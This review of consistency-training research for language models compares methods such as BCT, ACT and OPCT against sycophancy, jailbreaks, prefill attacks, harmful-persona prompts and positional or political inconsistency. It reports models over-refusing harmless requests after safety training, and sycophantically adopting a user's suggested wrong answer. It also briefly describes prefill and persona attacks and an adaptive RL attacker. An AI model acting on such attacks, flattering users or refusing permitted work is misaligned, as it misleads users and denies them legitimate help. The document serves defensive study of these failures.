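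The gap was much larger for jailbreaks. The table gives percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two test sets.

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6 | 75.7 |

ACT stopped about a third of the attacks that had succeeded before, and BCT stopped nine in ten. ACT also caused less over-refusal, but this does not make it the better trade-off, because one of the gentler BCT runs mentioned earlier might stop as many attacks as ACT while refusing as few harmless requests.

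ACT's best result was on Gemma 2 27B, where it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% and the model answered slightly more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests than before. But on Gemma 3 27B, ACT only reduced the success rate from 76.4% to 56.3%. Irpan and colleagues speculate that a model trained with ACT recognises fewer unsafe prompts than one trained with BCT, but also mistakes fewer harmless prompts for unsafe ones.

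Combining the two methods gave about the same result as BCT alone. The researchers suspect that the BCT gradients dominated those from ACT, which had a very small weight, so a better balance might still help. They recommend BCT, mainly because it is simpler to run.

### Are they the same solution?

If BCT and ACT changed the model in the same way, training with one should also reduce the other's loss. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B to be less sycophantic. The distance between clean and cued activations, which ACT is trained to reduce, rose during BCT, and BCT's output loss barely fell during ACT. Both methods still reduced sycophancy by similar amounts.

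The BCT result is more informative because it shows that a model's answers can become steadier while its internal states on the two prompts move further apart. Part of the increase in distance could be general drift, though. If the researchers measured distance from the original model's activations, as the ACT loss does, any fine-tuning that shifted the model's activations could increase it.

The ACT result may have a more mundane explanation. The output loss averages over every token of a saved response, and a model can switch from the wrong option to the right one without becoming much more likely to reproduce that text.

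### Matching other parts of the network

Gautam and colleagues added two methods that match other internal quantities. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) covers the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that handles token positions separately. It compares the values inside the MLP on the clean and cued prompts. Its loss is the average, over layers and shared tokens, of

1 − (h̃ · h) / (‖h̃‖ ‖h‖)

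where h is the clean vector and h̃ the cued one. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the loss is zero when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of zero, for example, but a squared distance of 25. The MLP weights stay frozen during training, so the model can lower the loss only by changing what attention passes to the MLP.

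Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares each head's attention weights on the clean and cued versions of a prompt. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. These weights form a probability distribution, so the researchers can measure the difference between versions with Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the comparison includes the cue's tokens, a head can match its clean pattern exactly only by giving them no weight. Of all these losses, this one comes closest to training the model to close a pathway. But it applies only to tokens in the prompt, so the model could still attend directly to the cue when generating the answer.

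They also tested which layers the loss should cover. MLPCT worked best on all layers, and they conclude from this that sycophancy circuits span the whole network. But AttCT worked best on the last quarter of layers alone, so the best choice of layers seems to depend on what the loss matches.

### Results by type of failure

The table compares all four methods, and lower is better in every row. The first row gives the biased reasoning rate on held-out cues as a fraction of the untrained model's rate, and the other rows are percentages.

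| Failure | Untrained | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, five models | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| ClearHarm attacks that succeed, five models | 35 | 36 | – | 37 | 27 |
| Adopts a harmful persona, Gemma 2 27B | 93 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Prefill attack rate, Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 0 | 80 | – | 36 |
| High distress after 20 rejections, Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 0 | 90 | 89 | 85 |

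In Gautam and colleagues' sycophancy tests, ACT and AttCT almost eliminated the effect of the cue, while BCT barely reduced it. Irpan and colleagues found ACT and BCT about equal after tuning the learning rate separately for each method. BCT was also unusually weak against jailbreaks in Gautam and colleagues' runs, so the gap may largely reflect how strongly each method was trained rather than what it matched. The near-perfect scores also apply only to multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. On a broader test of agreement with the user, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, the internal methods only reduced the rate from 90% to between 80% and 84%.

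AttCT was the best method against jailbreaks on average. On Gemma 3 27B, it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 49% to 24%. But on Qwen3-4B, it raised the rate from 6% to 27%, with similar rises on two other test sets. The table omits ACT because the paper gives figures for it in one place but says elsewhere that the researchers didn't test it.

The persona test fills the prompt with biographical facts, each harmless by itself, until the model starts to speak as the person described. All four methods used facts about Hitler as training data. BCT and MLPCT then stopped Gemma 2 27B from adopting any of 44 personas. However, MLPCT also lowered the average safety score of the model's answers under harmless personas from 90 to 60 out of 100. ACT's protection varied widely, from complete for the Hitler persona to none for Attila.

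In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. These words come after the prompt, so they cannot change the activations on the prompt's tokens. The internal losses are therefore zero from the start, and the model learns nothing from them. The attack rate in the table is how much more often the model complies with the prefill than without it. MLPCT on its own made the model perform worse in general, and the researchers give an attack rate for it only in combination with BCT. The combination reduced the rate to zero, as did BCT alone.

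This explains why internal matching doesn't help, but not why it does damage. ACT more than doubled the attack rate on Gemma 3 27B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it left the attack rate about the same but cut MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%. A loss of exactly zero should leave a model unchanged, so something else in those runs must have changed the weights.

For the last row, a user rejected every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, and a second model scored how distressed the replies sounded. BCT, which trained the model on calm replies, removed the distress entirely. The internal methods had no good target because the clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the conversation had no counterpart in it. Gautam and colleagues say all three made the model worse. They did on everyday requests, but ordinary instruction tuning also raised the share of highly distressed replies there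 from 62% to 78%, so much of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself. On mathematical puzzles, ACT slightly reduced that share, from 89% to 87%, although its average distress score rose.

In a LessWrong post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend internal matching when text around a request causes the fault and every affected token has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the fault develops during the response. The recommendation for internal matching rests mainly on the sycophancy results. The recommendation for BCT is better supported, at least for prefill attacks, where the internal losses cannot contain information about the attack.

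### The claim of unchanged capability

Gautam and colleagues write that, after every kind of training, all models stayed within "±0.02%" of their original performance on MMLU and MT-Bench. The appendix they cite for this covers school arithmetic, common-sense inference and factual accuracy, with 500 questions each, but neither MMLU nor MT-Bench. One changed answer among the 1,500 moves the average by 0.07 percentage points, so these tests could not detect a difference of 0.02%.

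The 0.02 may be a fraction, meaning two percentage points. The appendix results, where the largest change is a fall of 1.3 points, fit that reading, and so do the MMLU scores after sycophancy training. But both Gemma models have the same average as before training, to three decimal places, after all eight of their training runs. This is hard to believe when their behaviour changed so much. It could happen if the test ran without the trained adapters.

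Other results in the paper contradict the claim even if a two-point loss is allowed. Training Gemma 3 27B against distress with the internal methods lowered its MMLU score by 3.7 to 4.3 points and its MT-Bench score from 9.48 to between 9.16 and 9.26. BCT lowered MMLU by only 1.1 points but MT-Bench slightly further, to 9.10. Instruction tuning without any consistency loss lowered MMLU by 3.8 points, so the internal methods' loss terms may not have caused their MMLU drop. The largest drop was 8.8 points on Llama, after ACT training against prefill attacks. Capability did hold up well in the sycophancy runs.

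### Was a pathway removed?

To see what training had changed inside the model, Gautam and colleagues compared Gemma 3 4B with its four trained versions on 300 sycophancy prompts. For each method they computed the average change in activations at the last token of the prompt:

Δ = E[ h_trained(x) − h_original(x) ]

This gives each method a direction, and the researchers compared these directions by cosine similarity. In the middle of the network, the directions for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT were similar, with an average cosine of 0.75 at the attention outputs and 0.79 at the MLP outputs. The BCT direction was almost unrelated to those three there, and partly opposite to them in a deeper layer. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce the shared direction either.

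They conclude that the three internal methods share a pathway and that BCT makes a different correction. The similarity of the three directions is convincing, but the contrast with BCT is less so. In their results, BCT hardly changed this model's sycophancy. The biased reasoning rate on MMLU was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. If they analysed the same trained models, they compared three methods that worked with one that didn't.

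The researchers use "pathway" to mean a direction of change in the residual stream, rather than a chain of components carrying the cue. In one experiment, they added each method's direction to the untrained model and measured how the balance between the correct and suggested answers shifted. Subtracting the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer removed almost all of the effect. The architecture nearly guarantees this result, since layers pass information forward through the residual stream. The experiment also shows that adding a vector can change the answer while every original pathway stays in place.

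The researchers selected prompts where the untrained model gave the suggested wrong answer and the ACT-trained model gave the right one. On these prompts, they patched the trained model's residual stream vector at layer 26, at the last prompt token, into the untrained model. The untrained model then answered 78% of them correctly.

A single activation here is a vector of 2,560 numbers, taken late in the network from the position where the answer begins, so it may already contain the trained model's choice. The 78% therefore shows that the answer can be transferred from one place, but it reveals little about how training produced the answer or whether the mechanism is concentrated. A useful control would be to patch in the untrained model's own activations from the clean prompt. If those worked equally well, the result would not be specific to consistency training.

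Gautam and colleagues came closer to testing pathways in a separate study of jailbreaks on untrained models. Switching off selected attention heads made the models comply less often, while their behaviour on harmless requests changed little. Weakening the heads instead had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers did not check whether consistency training had changed what those heads do.

None of these experiments shows that training removed a pathway. For BCT, the activation distances in Irpan and colleagues' study suggest that the cue still changes the internal state and that later computation offsets its effect on the answer. ACT does reduce the difference on the shared tokens, but the heads that carried the cue may have stopped reading it, or other components may now cancel what those heads write. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning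 mostly makes shallow edits to a model's representations and circuitry, which would leave most of the old pathways in place. One could test whether they remain by removing the learned correction from a trained model and checking whether the sycophancy returns, or by tracing whether the original heads still carry the cue.

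## How are models trained to answer alike when a prompt is reworded, reformatted or reversed?

BCT and ACT both start from a clean prompt and train the model to treat the cued prompt the same way. A set of rewordings has no clean version to start from. "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" are equally good questions about a chest X-ray. If a model answers yes to one and no to the other, the researcher has to decide which answer to train towards. Some methods train the model's answer to each wording towards its answers to the others or towards the majority answer, and others use labelled answers.

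### Each wording teaches the others

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, introduced swarm distillation, which needs several prompts for the same task but no labelled answers. One prompt might ask whether a review is positive or negative, and another whether it is good or bad. For each example x, they picked random pairs of prompts, rᵢ and rⱼ, and trained the model to give its answer to the first prompt when it saw the second:

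L = − E[ log p_θ(ŷ | x, rⱼ) ], with ŷ drawn from q(· | x, rᵢ)

Here q, which each training step treats as fixed, is the model's current distribution over answers to the first prompt. Every prompt is the teacher in some pairs and the student in others, so the predictions move towards their average.

A model can give consistent answers across prompts simply by giving every example the same label. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues trained only small LoRA matrices and kept the last version of the model before a steady fall in Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that a model can't raise by using one label throughout.

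After training, T0, a model with 3 billion parameters, was more accurate on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points, when its predictions were averaged across all the prompts. But agreement between prompts, measured by kappa, sometimes fell when accuracy rose, or rose when accuracy fell. On ANLI R1, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.4% while kappa fell from 0.221 to 0.145. On WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. A version of the WSC model from earlier in training was more accurate than the model before training, but finding it required labelled examples.

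### Letting the wordings vote

Hejabi and colleagues replaced the average with a majority vote. In their method, Flip-Flop Consistency, the model answers each question in every available wording. If the model gives the same answer to more than half of the wordings, that answer becomes the training target. Otherwise, the question contributes nothing to the loss.

Suppose a model must choose between options A and B, and it picks A for three of five wordings of the question and B for the other two. The probability that two different wordings chosen at random give the same answer is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. If training succeeds, the model picks A for all five.

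| Right answer | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the majority answer is right on a share m of such questions, average accuracy moves from 0.4 + 0.2m to m, so it rises only if m is above one half. If m is exactly one half, agreement rises from 0.4 to 1 and accuracy does not change.

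Voting also discards how confident the model is under each wording. If the model gives A a probability of 0.55 under three wordings and 0.05 under the other two, A wins the vote. But A's average probability is only 0.35, so swarm distillation would move the model towards B.

Flip-Flop Consistency does take some account of confidence. Its loss has three terms:

- Consensus cross-entropy is the average of −log p(majority answer) over all the wordings, so it makes the majority answer more likely in each of them.
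- The flip term selects the most confident majority voters and averages their distributions. It then uses KL divergence to pull every other wording towards that average, more strongly when the gap between the two groups is larger.
- The last term reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the confident voters themselves.

For example, suppose three wordings favour A, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the method selects the two most confident, their average is 0.85. The flip term then raises the probability of A for the third wording, as well as for the two wordings that favour a different answer. The term no longer applies when all the wordings already agree with high confidence.

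### What Flip-Flop Consistency achieved

Hejabi and colleagues used the same 11 datasets as the swarm distillation study, with 4 to 15 prompt formats each. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. F1 measures accuracy, balancing false alarms against missed cases, and the spread is the standard deviation of F1 across formats.

| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Spread of F1 |
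|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Consensus cross-entropy only | 78.5 | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | 78.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |

The vote did nearly all the work. The other two terms added 0.6 points of F1 and no agreement.

The gains were very uneven. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, F1 rose from 35.4 to 70.3. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0 to 87.0 but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The untrained model's majority answers were least reliable on WiC, so this result looks like the case in the second row of the worked example. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had similar average gains, but on WiC its agreement rose by 5.6 points while its F1 fell by 5.6.

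The method also helped on formats the model had not seen in training. Training on five formats of RTE, another inference dataset, improved both agreement and F1 on the other five. Results were broadly similar on the three ANLI datasets, although adding more training formats slightly lowered the scores on one of them.

To test transfer to new tasks, the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the ten others. Agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations and F1 in 74, and both gained about 7.5 points on average. However, they did not train on WiC or the two other datasets where the method had worked poorly. The gains would probably be smaller for someone who doesn't know in advance whether the majority is reliable.

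The final-layer vectors just before the answer became slightly more similar across wordings, with average cosine similarity rising by 0.04. The model computes its answers from these vectors, so we would expect some convergence when the answers agree more. We cannot tell from this increase whether the model uses fewer pathways.

### Training on the correct answer

If labelled answers are available, researchers can train the model on those instead of relying on its own choice. *RoParQ* (2025) describes fine-tuning on paraphrases that share a correct answer, with reasoning included. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's consistency score, which is based on how much accuracy varies between paraphrases, from 2.186 to 2.629. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instead focuses training on paraphrases that are difficult for models.

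*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration of why labels help. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images, to give the same yes-or-no distribution for both members of a paraphrase pair. With only this loss, the model learned the empty solution described earlier, answering "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance.

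They then added a loss for wrong answers. On 158 questions about chest X-rays, the share of pairs with different answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or about three more wrong answers. On a second set of X-rays, disagreement fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Labels thus prevented the collapse with little or no drop in accuracy, but they are expensive in medicine because an expert usually has to provide them.

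### Changing the order of the options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question usually doesn't change its meaning, and a program can check whether the model chose the same content under a different letter. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this in reinforcement learning with labelled answers. The method builds on GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

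One method presents each multiple-choice question with its options in five orders, made up of the four rotations and a full reversal. A response earns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It earns another +1 if it matches the most common choice across all the orders, and −1 otherwise. The method compares each response's reward with the average over all the orders, so a response to an easy order is also measured against responses to the hard ones.

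They also trained models to judge which of two chatbot responses is better, showing each pair in both orders. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench comparisons:

| Training | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 22.2 | 3.0 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.6 | 65.4 | 15.2 | 75.7 |
| With order consistency | 88.0 | 71.7 | 16.3 | 77.6 |

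The untrained model changed its choice in three quarters of the pairs when the responses swapped places. Ordinary training on correct answers fixed most of this, and the consistency method added a smaller improvement. Overall accuracy improved, but many of the judgements that had changed with the order became consistently wrong. The share of pairs that the model judged wrongly in both orders rose from 3.0% to 16.3%.

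The method's extra benefit was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Qwen3-8B, the most common answer's share across all 24 orders of the answer options was 48.2% before training, 63.2% after ordinary GRPO and 72.4% with order consistency. Accuracy was 32.5%, 40.4% and 42.3% respectively. Doubling the weight of the consistency reward on Llama raised agreement on MT-Bench by 0.6 points but lowered accuracy by 1.1.

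Some of what the model learned was specific to the training format, in which moving an option also changed its letter. On PreferenceBench, another set of comparisons, the trained model's agreement was 87.2% when positions and letters changed together, but 66.9% when only the positions changed and 62.8% when only the letters changed.

Easy tests can also hide position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites work by Tamba, who tested four commercial models and could detect the bias only on tasks with base accuracy between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, too few answers were left to change for the bias to show.

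### Agreement across languages

Translations raise the question of which answer to follow more sharply, since most models are better in English than in, say, Swahili. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduced direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which combines the model's answers in two languages by multiplying their probabilities. With x₁ for a question, x₂ for its translation and ρ for the original model, the target is

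π*(y | x₁) ∝ ρ(y | x₁) × ρ(y′ | x₂)^β₁

where y′ is the translation of answer y. The number β₁ sets how much the second language influences the first. A second number, β₂, does the same in the other direction, and the researchers keep β₁β₂ = 1.

In an invented example with two answer options, the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. With both βs at 1, the products are 0.36 for the right option and 0.06 for the wrong one, which normalise to a target of 0.86 for the right option in both languages. Averaging would give 0.65. Multiplying favours the more confident language, which helps if confident answers are more likely to be right. That seems to be the case for Qwen2.5-14B, whose answer distributions had an average entropy of 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong.

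Liu and colleagues trained this model on 12 languages together, without labelled answers. Its consistency score, which compares how the model ranks the possible answers in each language, rose from 68.6 to 79.2. On the same general-knowledge test, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.5% in English and from 58.1% to 67.7% in the other languages. English accuracy rose by 0.4 to 7.5 points in four other models.

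An earlier method that trains on a majority vote across languages did worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised consistency by 3.0 points but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 points in other languages. Liu and colleagues blame near-random votes in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But they excluded both languages from this experiment, so the cause is unclear.

They studied Swahili separately, pairing it with English and varying which language led. Consistency before training was 49.4.

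| Which language leads | Consistency after | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.6 | about 0 | +4.2 |
| Neither | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |

A researcher who chose between these three models on consistency alone would pick the least accurate one, which had lost nearly 12 points in English.

The gains carried over to new subjects. Training Qwen2.5-14B on 390 microeconomics questions made it about 11 points more consistent in other subjects, with little loss of accuracy in English. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to improve consistency much less. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) reports no significant gain from it, but a clear gain from training objectives that explicitly match words across languages.

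### Opposing political topics

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, apply the idea to prompts with different meanings. For example, a model may write a harsh critique of Christianity but decline to write one of Islam. The model should be equally willing to help with both and should frame the subject in the same way, even though the content will differ, so the goal is closer to equivariance than to invariance.

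Their test set has 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Five templates ask the model to describe each topic as good, bad, right or wrong, which gives 1,000 pairs of prompts. A judge model scores each pair of responses for differences in framing, which the researchers call sentiment consistency. For helpfulness consistency, they average the judge's scores for individual responses. Despite its name, this measure doesn't compare the two sides, so a model that helps one side fully and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both.

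The training data consists of about 1,000 other prompts, based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half ask how good or bad a particular position or person is, and the reward for these depends on helpfulness. The other half say "Tell me about" a topic. For these, a judge places the response on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The middle of the scale earns 4 points and the ends earn 1. The researchers multiply this score by 3 for a helpful response, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a broken one, so a balanced but evasive response earns 4 points out of a possible 12. The symmetry comes from holding every response to the same standard, as no reward compares the responses to two opposing prompts.

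Training raised Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 judged these tests, while Gemini had judged the training. On a separate benchmark of opposing political requests, the share that Qwen3-14B handled even-handedly rose from 82% to 98%. Its policy preferences also moved towards the centre, although the training did not target them.

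Phan and colleagues say that the training preserves overall helpfulness, but their evidence comes only from political prompts. They give no scores for general knowledge, mathematics or coding. Training on 1,000 prompts might well leave these abilities intact, but one of Han and colleagues' models lost most of its mathematical ability after BCT on only 100 requests.

### When the prompts are not equivalent

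All these methods depend on someone pairing the prompts correctly. Reordering answer options is the safest case, but even there "all of the above" changes meaning if it moves to the top. Translation is riskier, because someone who asks in Japanese which number to call for an ambulance probably needs a different answer from someone who asks in English. Liu and colleagues warn that strict consistency could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures.

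Researchers often ask other language models whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning of a prompt. *Hallucination-R1* reports that judge models of different designs largely agree on this. Their agreement suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but the judges can all miss the same change in meaning.

People disagree about which political prompts count as equivalent. The pairs in Phan and colleagues' test include veganism and the carnivore diet, and one template asks for evidence that each is good. If the evidence for one diet is stronger, an accurate model should sound more confident about it, but the judge may count this as bias. The researchers acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position, and they list false balance as a form of manipulation. They expect the training to leave consensus positions unchanged, but they did not test whether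 the trained model's claims remained accurate.

The medical study gives a clearer example. "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" ask about the same condition but need opposite answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature inside MedGemma, a recurring pattern in its activations, that was strongly active on one X-ray when the question asked whether the condition was present and exactly zero when it asked whether the condition could be ruled out. The same feature also contributed to an unwanted change of answer between two true paraphrases, and reversing the feature's change undid 28% of that shift. Training a model to ignore this feature might make it steadier across paraphrases but worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

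A majority vote would make such a mistake worse. Suppose someone groups three questions about whether a condition is present with two about whether a doctor can exclude it, and the model answers all five correctly. The vote is three to two, so Flip-Flop Consistency would train the model to change the two minority answers. Agreement would rise from 0.4 to 1, while accuracy would fall from 1 to 0.6. A researcher without labelled answers could measure the rise in agreement but not the fall in accuracy.

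## Does training on fresh samples or outcome rates lower the cost?

BCT can damage a model even when the model wrote its own training data. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this by letting the model answer the cued prompt freely and then grading the answer. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) grades every token, while rate matching consistency training (RMCT) grades a single outcome, such as whether the model picked the option the user suggested. OPCT usually preserved general ability better than BCT, but one model still lost about 20 points on science and mathematics tests. RMCT reduced sycophancy and mostly left models as likely to mention the cue as before, whereas BCT made them mention it much less. OPCT and RMCT both need several times as much computation as BCT.

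### Why fixed responses can do damage

Han and colleagues trained each model on its own saved responses, as Irpan and colleagues require. BCT still badly damaged gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so using the model's own responses evidently did not make the training safe.

One possible cause is that a single saved response poorly represents the range of responses a model might write. Suppose a model starts its answer to the clean prompt with "First" 70% of the time and "The" 30% of the time, and the saved response starts with "First". The BCT loss keeps falling until "First" has a probability of 1 on the cued prompt, so training removes the other opening even though nothing was wrong with it. With many saved responses per prompt, this effect would average out, but Han and colleagues saved only one per prompt in their sycophancy and jailbreak runs.

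A model trained on a saved response also learns only how to continue that response, not what to write if its answer starts differently. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, showed this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had been trained on fixed refusals to refuse jailbreaks. When they forced the model to start with the first few tokens of a compliant answer, it refused far less often, and either complied or produced broken text.

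They also prove that two models can have the same training loss on fixed responses even if one always stops complying after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions at different points are independent. In a real network they share weights, so the proof shows that the loss allows either behaviour, but not which one the network will learn.

Fixed data can also teach a model accidental features of the responses. Some of gpt-oss-20b's saved answers to the sycophancy questions hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion, and the software stored them without a reasoning section. Training on these taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. Han and colleagues had to remove the faulty examples, which left 12,266 of the 14,222 training pairs.

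### Grading the model's own answers

OPCT starts with two copies of the same model. The student is the copy in training, and the teacher stays frozen. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student answers the cued prompt x.
2. The teacher reads the clean prompt x₀ followed by the student's answer, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
3. Training makes tokens less likely if the student favours them more than the teacher does, and more likely if it favours them less.

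For the token yₜ, with y₍<t₎ for the tokens before it, the penalty is

δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log p₀(yₜ | x₀, y₍<t₎)

Suppose the student is choosing between A, which the user suggested, and C. The student gives A a probability of 0.6, while the teacher, which has not seen the suggestion, gives it 0.2. If the student writes A, the penalty is ln(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.10. If it writes C, the penalty is ln(0.4 / 0.8), or about −0.69, which counts as a reward. The average penalty is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.38. Once the student also gives A a probability of 0.2, both penalties are zero, and the penalty no longer pushes the student to change its answer.

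Added up over a response and averaged over the student's responses, the penalties give

KL( p_θ(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x₀) )

This is the KL divergence that BCT reduces, but in the opposite direction. Both directions reach zero at the same point, but they weight mistakes differently before then. BCT penalises the student for making the teacher's responses unlikely, while OPCT penalises it for writing things the teacher would not have written. OPCT also scores the mistakes the student actually makes, including starting to comply with a harmful request.

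The frozen teacher prevents the student from giving every prompt the same reply, because doing so would incur a large penalty. But, as with BCT, the student also learns any mistakes the teacher makes on clean prompts.

### Results on sycophancy

Han and colleagues tested OPCT on Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron-30B, an open-weight model from NVIDIA. The training data paired 4,998 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with remarks favouring a wrong answer. The test used 2,000 other MMLU questions with similar remarks.

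The table shows how often each model picked the suggested wrong answer, in per cent. The figures in brackets are biased reasoning rates, which subtract how often the model picked that answer without the remark.

| Model | Untrained | Fixed responses | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 (10.3) | 12.9 (6.6) | 8.6 (2.5) |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 (13.3) | 12.0 (6.6) | 8.9 (3.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 (5.6) | 8.7 (3.3) | 6.7 (1.2) |
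| Average | 15.4 (9.7) | 11.2 (5.5) | 8.1 (2.4) |

The abstract reports that OPCT nearly halved the sycophancy rate, from 15.4% to 8.1%. This understates the result, because the models would have picked the suggested answer 5% to 6% of the time even without the remark. By the figures in brackets, OPCT removed about three quarters of the remark's effect, and fixed-response training removed a little over two fifths. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed.

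After OPCT, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer with and without the remark 89.5% of the time, up from 84.3%. About one answer in ten still changed, although the net shift towards the user's suggestion was only 2.5 points.

Han and colleagues also used the method to teach models to give safety warnings. The teacher's prompt contained a fact that the student's did not, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, so the two prompts were not equivalent. The aim was for the student to recall the fact without being given it. OPCT did better than fixed-response training on two of three models and about as well on the third. However, Llama 3.1 8B refused more harmless questions on related subjects, and its score for answering them fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

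### Jailbreaks and attackers that adapt

BCT and OPCT both stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker could read the target's replies and revise its prompt up to four times per session, and it had eight sessions for each harmful request. The table gives the percentage of 83 held-out requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once.

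| Model | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Other parts of the paper give different figures for BCT. According to the abstract, BCT stopped 87% of the attacks on average. The introduction has the attacker succeeding on 87% of the requests, which seems to reverse the abstract's figure. The results section gives the attacker's average success rate as 5%. The table implies an average success rate of 9.6% against BCT and 0.4% against OPCT.

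OPCT was clearly more robust on the two Qwen models. Where its measured rate was zero, the true rate could be as high as 4.4%, because the test used 83 requests.

### What happened to general ability

Han and colleagues gave every trained model three further tests. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, MATH-500 of 500 mathematics problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, for instance about length or format. These are the percentages after jailbreak training, in the order untrained, BCT, OPCT:

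| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9, 39.4, 43.4 | 89.2, 87.6, 88.6 | 84.3, 45.3, 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1, 16.7, 37.9 | 80.8, 57.4, 59.2 | 84.1, 76.9, 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6, 3.5, 57.6 | 90.6, 6.8, 88.4 | 74.1, 10.2, 62.1 |

BCT nearly destroyed gpt-oss-20b's performance, while OPCT preserved most of it. After BCT, the model scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Han and colleagues mention heavy over-refusal in this model. It may therefore have kept some of its knowledge, but users would have had little access to it.

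The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title doesn't describe these results well. After OPCT, Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and nearly 22 on MATH-500, where BCT did only slightly worse. Qwen3-4B lost 16 points on IFEval, and gpt-oss-20b lost 12.

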